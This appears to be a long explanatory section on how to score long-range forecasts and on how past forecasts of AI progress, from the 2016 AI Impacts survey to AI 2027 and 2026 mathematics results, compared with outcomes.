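The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.99, but their logarithmic scores are 3.5 and 5.6. A forecaster who said 0% would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. For this reason, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) recommends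 the logarithmic score for catastrophes.

### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability they use. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

Suppose two forecasters, Nora and Tomas, predict the same ten events, two of which happen. Nora gives every event a 20% chance. Tomas gives a 70% chance to three events, including the two that happen, and 10% to the other seven.

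| | Nora | Tomas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average Brier score | 0.160 | 0.074 |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.500 | 0.265 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.007 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.093 |

The average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

Calibration error compares each probability a forecaster used with the share of those events that happened. It is the squared difference between the two, averaged over all the questions. Discrimination is the average squared difference between those shares and the overall rate, here 20%. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Nora is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events to expect. Tomas's forecasts do, which makes them much more useful even though they are slightly miscalibrated.

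### Baselines

Tomas's 0.074 is impressive only because the questions were hard enough for Nora's method to score 0.16. If just 2% of the events on a list happen, someone who says 0% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.02. A forecaster with 0.03 on that list has a score that looks excellent and has done worse than a person who didn't read the questions. A common way to adjust for this is:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

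Against Nora's baseline, Tomas has a skill of 54%.

The baseline should be the best forecast available without much thought. A forecast of no change is reasonable for national borders but too easy to beat for AI benchmarks, where scores have risen for years. There, a forecaster should have to beat a continued trend. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested six statistical models on ten economic variables. For variables that tend to wander, a random walk was reasonably calibrated at 10 and 25 years. This model centres the forecast on today's value and widens the range over time. For variables that tend to return to their average, a model that predicts a gradual return did about as well. No model was well calibrated at 50 years. A prediction that AI will transform the economy by 2050 can therefore be compared with a decent baseline,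 but there may not be one for a prediction about 2076.

### Scoring a date before the event happens

A forecast that spreads probability over many years can be scored before the event happens. If the forecaster gave probability F(T) to the event happening by year T, and it hasn't happened by then, the logarithmic score so far is −ln(1 − F(T)). If the event happens, the score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the year it happened.

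Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10%. If 2030 ends without AGI, their logarithmic scores are 0.69 and 0.11, where lower is better, and the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 to one. If AGI instead arrives in 2029, a year to which they gave 12% and 2%, the evidence favours the first forecaster by six to one. Years without AGI are usually weak evidence against early dates, but its arrival can be strong evidence for them.

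In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5% for 10 years and 11% for 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. By 2022, the 10-year and 25-year deadlines had passed without an attack, and the specialists' average Brier score was 0.01, against 0.06 for the rest (lower is better).

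The sixfold difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. If we treat each group's average as a single forecast, the specialists gave 25 years without a nuclear attack a probability only 0.89 ÷ 0.82 = 1.09 times as high as the others did. One attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with scores of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years, and the 100-year forecasts stay open until 2097.

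### Why forty AI questions may be worth two

Forecasters can get more evidence by answering more questions, but only if the answers are fairly independent. If every pair of n results has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent results. The number of independent questions that would be equally informative is therefore:

effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

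With 40 questions and r = 0.5, the effective number of questions is 40 ÷ 20.5, or about two. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Even at r = 0.1, 40 questions count as only about eight.

AI questions are likely to be highly correlated, like the five benchmark records mentioned earlier, so a forecaster who is too cautious about one will probably be too cautious about all of them.

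Suppose a forecaster gives 40 events a 20% chance each, and 16 happen instead of the expected eight. If the events are independent, the standard deviation is 2.5, and a result this far off is very strong evidence of bad calibration. If every pair of events has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 11.5, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily get the same result.

Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts defend forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI by arguing that the misses between 2022 and 2026 may be "one big correlated failure". This argument works for misses within a single batch of forecasts, but less well for misses in the same direction year after year, because a forecaster can see last year's error before making this year's forecast. A better test would spread its questions over several years and over outcomes with different causes, and would count each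 cluster of related questions roughly once.

### How to pass a test while knowing nothing

Nora needed to know that about a fifth of the events would happen. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. Imagine someone who must give a chance of rain every day, in steps of ten percentage points, and who knows nothing about weather:

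1. They keep a separate record for each number they use. After "0%", it can't have rained less often than they said, and after "100%", it can't have rained more often.
2. Somewhere between those extremes there must be two neighbouring numbers, say 30% and 40%, where it has rained at least 30% of the time after "30%" and at most 40% of the time after "40%".
3. They choose between those two numbers at random. A rainy day would improve the 40% record, and a dry day would improve the 30% record. With the right odds, the errors cancel out on average.

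A weather forecaster can use a random method to choose probabilities so that, over a long enough period, each probability they use often is close to how frequently the event occurred when they gave it. This works whatever the weather does, as long as the weather can't react to the random choice.

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a much broader result about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of observations. If such a test would very probably pass someone who knew the true probabilities, then someone who doesn't know them can very probably pass it too. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew which probabilities nature was using could pass by reporting them, so the minimax theorem from game theory implies that a single random strategy will very probably pass whatever nature does. The economist Colin Stewart notes that later work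 extended the result to very general conditions. He found one way around it, which is to let the test fail true experts in a few cases that the tester initially considers improbable.

These theorems are hard to exploit in practice. Foster and Vohra's method needs the answer to each question before the next forecast, which nobody predicting AGI will get, and Sandroni's proof doesn't provide an easy way to compute the winning strategy. Forecasters can look good much more easily by choosing easy questions. Still, the theorems are a strong reason not to treat good calibration as proof of knowledge.

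Comparing two forecasters can avoid the problem. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on reputation can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test starts with even odds between the two and, after each event, multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If Ana knows the true probabilities and Ben doesn't, the odds in Ben's favor have an expected value of 1 at every stage, so his chance of ever being 20 times ahead is at most one in 20. He can keep level only by making nearly the same forecasts as Ana, and then it hardly matters whom we trust. The logarithm of the odds is the difference between their total logarithmic scores, so comparing those scores on the same questions amounts to the same test.

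*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and another gives 60% on the same set of days, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass in the long run, and an ignorant one will fail except in rare cases.

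*Comparative Testing of Experts* assumes that one of the two forecasters is informed, but for AGI there may be no informed forecaster, and the winner would then only be less wrong than the loser. Feinberg and Stewart partly address this with a related test that several ignorant forecasters can't all manipulate at once, though some true experts fail it. *On comparison of expert* (2017) defends comparison on practical grounds, because someone who rejects an expert has to rely on another expert or on their own intuition, and so is comparing forecasters anyway.

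Another approach is to restrict what forecasters may claim. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) considers theories whose details an expert can learn from data. The expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies, and an ignorant expert can't manipulate the test. Similarly, a timeline modeler who expects the growth of time horizons to become faster than exponential could name the month by which the data should show it.

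### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Most past long-range forecasts are very hard to score, which makes it difficult to learn from them how well people predict events decades ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such evidence for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on long-range forecasts when making grants. He found seven obstacles to using past forecasts this way.

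| Obstacle | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Vague wording | A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't define "reliable". |
| No good record of the outcome | A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Two sources for the true figure disagreed, and one counted only from age 15. |
| No stated confidence | Being right half the time is good calibration for someone who was 50% sure and terrible for someone who was 90% sure. |
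| No baseline | "World population will be above 5 billion in ten years" is correct but takes no skill. |
| Weak incentives | As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in the best-known long-range studies went back to check the forecasts. |
| Unclear causes | Unless researchers assign methods at random, one method may win because better forecasters chose it. |
| Doubtful relevance | Most questions in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. |

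Forecasters can prevent most of these problems when they write the question. If the wording is vague, they can name a judge in advance, an approach that Muehlhauser describes and that the 2022 tournament used when it named Bostrom. One Metaculus question asked whether two companies would produce fairly convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and a panel of three physicists would settle any disagreement. With questions like this, forecasters also have to allow for the chance that the judges never give a verdict.

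Doubtful relevance is harder to fix. Muehlhauser did find one mildly encouraging sign in the Good Judgment Project's data, where superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Their accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods too, but the data stop far short of ten years.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 Philip Tetlock, who later co-founded the Good Judgment Project, put long-range questions to 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. He asked how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, 11 of them specialists, and added 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. The last deadlines passed in 2022.

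Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two baselines. One predicted no change. The other used the frequency with which such events actually happened as its forecast for every question, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Brier scores | No change | True frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
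| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the proliferation specialists' score was half that of a baseline that used information from the future. Their advantage over the other forecasters came almost entirely from discrimination. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years and 9% to the rest, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On questions about borders, everyone beat the baselines, but specialists did no better than non-specialists.

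This is evidence against the view that nobody can forecast decades ahead. In 2015, Tetlock had co-written that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small. They chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have a chance of being right, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had no options between 0% and 10%, so 65% of answers were 0%.

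The effective sample is even smaller, because the main comparison of specialists with non-specialists treats 126 combinations of country, year asked and deadline as separate observations. Only three countries changed status (India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006), and several combinations repeat the same change. The specialists may well have been better, but the significance test overstates the certainty of this.

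Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the engineering follows well-understood principles, while there are no comparable principles for predicting when borders will change. If so, specialists may have a larger advantage in forecasting AI's inputs, such as chips and training compute, than what people or AI systems will do with the results. This is a guess based on two subjects, and AGI, unlike the spread of nuclear weapons, has no past cases to learn from.

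### Is AGI always twenty years away?

The best-known analysis of past AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), contained a serious mistake. They started with 257 predictions made since 1950, found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. The experts' dates often differed by 50 years.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about the dates people predict for AI. The first was that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. This theory did poorly, since only 22% of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of it. The second was that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, near enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass anyone. This theory did better, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13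 of 33 others fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else.

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts came from misreading a spreadsheet. The column they used recorded how people reached a prediction, rather than who they were, and Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong recounted the predictions using a proper classification. The recount showed that the groups do differ, with the strongest clustering among the people most committed to AGI. The share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone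 else.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate problem with the comparison to failed predictions. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if its date was less than 22 years ahead. Failed predictions therefore have short horizons almost by definition, so their resemblance to newer predictions doesn't show that the newer ones will fail too.

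A forecaster who said in both 1990 and 2010 that AGI was 20 years away could have been consistent. If AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't yet arrived, and nothing that happens changes that figure, the median date is always 20 years away. But AI research changed a great deal between 1990 and 2010, and if forecasters didn't take those changes into account, that counts somewhat against their forecasts.

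The archive of 95 predictions is also narrower than its size suggests. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with only 65, which leaves out duplicates, survey results and statements that weren't about general AI. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and one set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. He also warns that some famous failed predictions are doubtful. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought adult-level AI was more than 50 years away.

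Recent forecasts fit poorly with the theory that people always predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The 2024 figure is within that range, but the 2016 figure was 20 years above it. In 2018, according to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2070, 52 years away. The theory describes some groups at some times, and it is a poor reason to dismiss a forecast made today.

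### Scoring by agreement

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for extinction by 2100, needs no outcome. A simple version is:

score = (your guess − the other group's median)²

The idea is that if you expect the others to think carefully about the evidence, the best way to predict their answer is to think carefully about it yourself.

But if everyone's forecasts and guesses about others' forecasts rose by ten percentage points, every score would stay the same, so the scores can't be used to tell whether 3% or 13% is closer to the truth. People can also score worse by using what they know. METR's researchers saw results from three unreleased models at Anthropic, but to score well against outsiders, they would have had to predict what people without those results would say. A published median makes the problem worse, because copying it is easier than working out a forecast.

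The commentary *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes from a tournament's early results that the long-range answers read "more like opinion polls" than forecasts. That seems right for questions where answers can be scored only by how closely forecasters agree, but it is too harsh for a forecast such as AGI by 2030, which will turn out to be right or wrong.

Researchers can also check whether one person's answers fit together, which needs neither an outcome nor other forecasters. If the chance of a nuclear attack is 1% every year, independently of earlier years, the chance over a century is:

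1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

Someone who puts the risk at 1% for each year and 5% for the century has made a mistake, or must explain why the danger will fall. In the 25-year study, forecasters' longer-range answers differed by an average of 8 percentage points from what this formula implied, given their five-year answers. Tetlock and colleagues think that coherent forecasters were also more accurate, but their evidence is weak, because specialists weren't significantly more coherent than the others. Coherence also doesn't show that the starting number is right, since a forecaster who puts the yearly risk at 0.001% and one who puts it at 10% can both be perfectly coherent.

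## How forecasts of recent AI progress have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The record of scored forecasts goes back to 2016 and has two main exceptions. Volunteers in a 2024 survey predicted the next year's benchmark scores about correctly, and the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. Most of the scored forecasts looked one to three years ahead. They test how well people understood recent progress, which is only indirect evidence about their dates for AGI.

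### The same milestones in 2016 and 2022

In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay for high school. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the researchers expected, six came later, and two came exactly when expected. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2023, and it hadn't.

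Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast date and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
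| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best human *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |

The 2022 respondents predicted dates for some things AI had already done. For example, a program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019. The respondents did no better on milestones AI had not yet reached. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five that they had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

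Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years based on how hard a task sounded, regardless of when they were asked. Someone who thinks "hard but not impossible" means six years would answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about halfway between no change and the six-year shift this habit would produce. If he is right, the first group's accuracy was partly luck. That seems likely, since the second group had six more years of evidence and did much worse. Several of the second group's nine errors came from a single product, though, so they aren't nine separate mistakes.

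### Early contests

Platforms were scoring AI forecasts before ChatGPT. Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress, ran a tournament from December 2018 to December 2019 with 100 questions and 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by then. That is 42% lower than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question, which is a very weak baseline. Vasco Grilo later compared 56 AI questions on Metaculus with the platform's full set of 1,373 yes-or-no questions. Alexander reports that forecasters beat a simple formula based on past frequencies on both sets, but that their advantage was about 30% smaller on AI. The AI questions may just have been harder.

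Forecasts of benchmark scores went wrong sooner. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, held a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted the best AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the superforecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. Sarma and colleagues note that AI experts also underestimated the scores, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* says the experts did so by more than the superforecasters.

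Steinhardt also made his own forecasts for 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. Both were near the middle, which suggests that one large miss can be enough for a forecaster to adjust, though two results are a small sample.

### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022, around the time researchers were answering the second survey. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY tests how well a system understands long passages. The last row is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

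| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four results surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, but they surprised the superforecasters more. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to one. If they count as one event, we should use the geometric mean of the ratios, which favours the experts by 2.8 to one. The second figure is much closer to the truth, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, and two of them were in competition mathematics.

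Even 2.8 may overstate how well the experts did, because the institute picked out these four questions as the biggest surprises. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The climate questions help explain how the superforecasters matched the experts' overall accuracy despite doing worse on AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters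 expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The questions somewhat favored the rules, because many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone who claims special insight into AI over the next three years should have to show that they can beat the trend rule.

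To find out whose views on long-term danger deserved more trust, the organisers sorted participants by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither people who think extinction unlikely nor people who fear it can cite accuracy in the tournament as support. Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-term risk, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and a rough measure will correlate weakly with almost anything.

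### Biology

Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI could help with biology. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Both groups expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. According to Epoch AI, both groups drastically underestimated "uplift", the help that AI gives people who lack the expertise.

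The median expert in that study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model passed the virology test. The part of this forecast about the capability was wrong. The predicted fivefold rise in risk is still untested, and at 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic would take about 46 years to pass 50%.

### The volunteers who forecast 2025

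The 421 volunteers who answered AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 were a very different group. They tended to expect HLMI early and to worry about it a lot. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI reports how their median forecasts for the end of 2025 turned out.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
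| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a strong human solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
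| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The volunteers' forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Their forecasts for hacking were too low, partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that invited scrutiny. Their overestimate on SWE-bench is harder to explain. Several reasonably expected companies to train hard for a benchmark they liked to advertise. Faulty questions don't seem to have capped the scores, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

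They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its danger rating for cybersecurity during the year, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions is a very small sample. Most of the error came from the 30% forecast, which was low because forecasters doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

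Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. She scored her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath, while her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low. She pointed out that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating AI's value in the real world.

### AI 2027 against events

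AI 2027 contains many numerical predictions with dates so that people could check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace in February 2026 was about 0.65.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
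| Leading company's revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion a year | about $20 billion |
| Company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the next American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Scores on SWE-bench rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 13 in the scenario. METR's time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original timeline model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

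The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and their median gives 84%. The AI Futures Project averaged within each category first because its researchers are less uncertain about computing power than about what AI will be able to do with it. That choice is reasonable, and it gives a lower pace of 58–66%.

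In August, AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and colleagues used 75% as their central figure. Unlike the earlier estimate of 65%, this one left out the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where the scenario had been much too fast, and about late-2025 computing power, where it had been roughly right. Leaving out the benchmarks should raise the estimate and leaving out computing power probably lowers it, so it isn't clear how much of the rise from 65% to 75% reflects faster AI progress. The scenario's least accurate prediction was about how much public attention AI would get. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

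The strangest result concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, the authors graded the pace of this speed-up at only 17%, which made it look like the part of AI 2027 that was failing most clearly. One of them commented on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was so low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. METR's trial, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI, had come out after the scenario. The speed-up grew a good deal during 2025, but only to about the level the authors had originally estimated for early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the same measure five months ahead of the scenario.

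As Todd notes, AI 2027 described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. A pace below 1 therefore doesn't mean that they were too optimistic overall. In a central run at the scenario's speed, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while Lifland's median was 2030. His median implied less than half the scenario's pace, and progress has been faster than that.

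### The expert panel and Todd's review

Some of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions came due as early as the end of 2025. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed and scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
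| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

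Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters also assigned lower probabilities to the AI results than experts did.

The FrontierMath forecasts are especially hard to excuse. AI Digest's volunteers correctly predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025. More than half a year later, with more results to go on, most of the panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* stressed in 2025 that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. On these questions, that gap was mostly due to the panel's error.

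### Mathematics

No aggregate forecast came close on mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to produce its first theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066. The 2022 group expected them in 2037. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents to the 2023 survey expected such theorems to take 22 years. They expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. By December 2024, the median date for the second milestone had moved slightly later, to about 2054, even as the date for HLMI moved earlier.

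In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* called it the most significant in a year of advances. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. OpenAI had proved a weaker version in October, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime.

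The survey's median was wrong by 28 years, but that overstates how wrong a typical respondent was. Someone who thinks a result has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median 30 years away, gives it this chance within two years:

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The panel's median expert forecast an easier event, in which AI either solves one or substantially helps, and gave it 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Forecasts between 4.5% and 10% are bad misses on an event that happened, but even a good forecaster will have a few such misses in every hundred forecasts. The failure to update as results came in is much harder to excuse. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected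 it in 2035. By then AI had solved hundreds of long-standing problems in two months, including the weaker version of this one.

Individual forecasters with good records also missed the recent progress in mathematics. Cotra listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by December 2026, including writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or computer science journal would publish. She expected to be right about four of the five. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

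Todd says that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many others probably expected the same, which was natural because no earlier system had crossed that gap. It is still unclear how much we can infer from the proofs about other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Forecasters who were wrong about the mathematics may therefore have been less wrong about AGI than the 28 years suggest.

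### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders' best-known AI forecasts have mostly not come true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public forecasts by September 2026 and counted one as correct, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth came from a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, who had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

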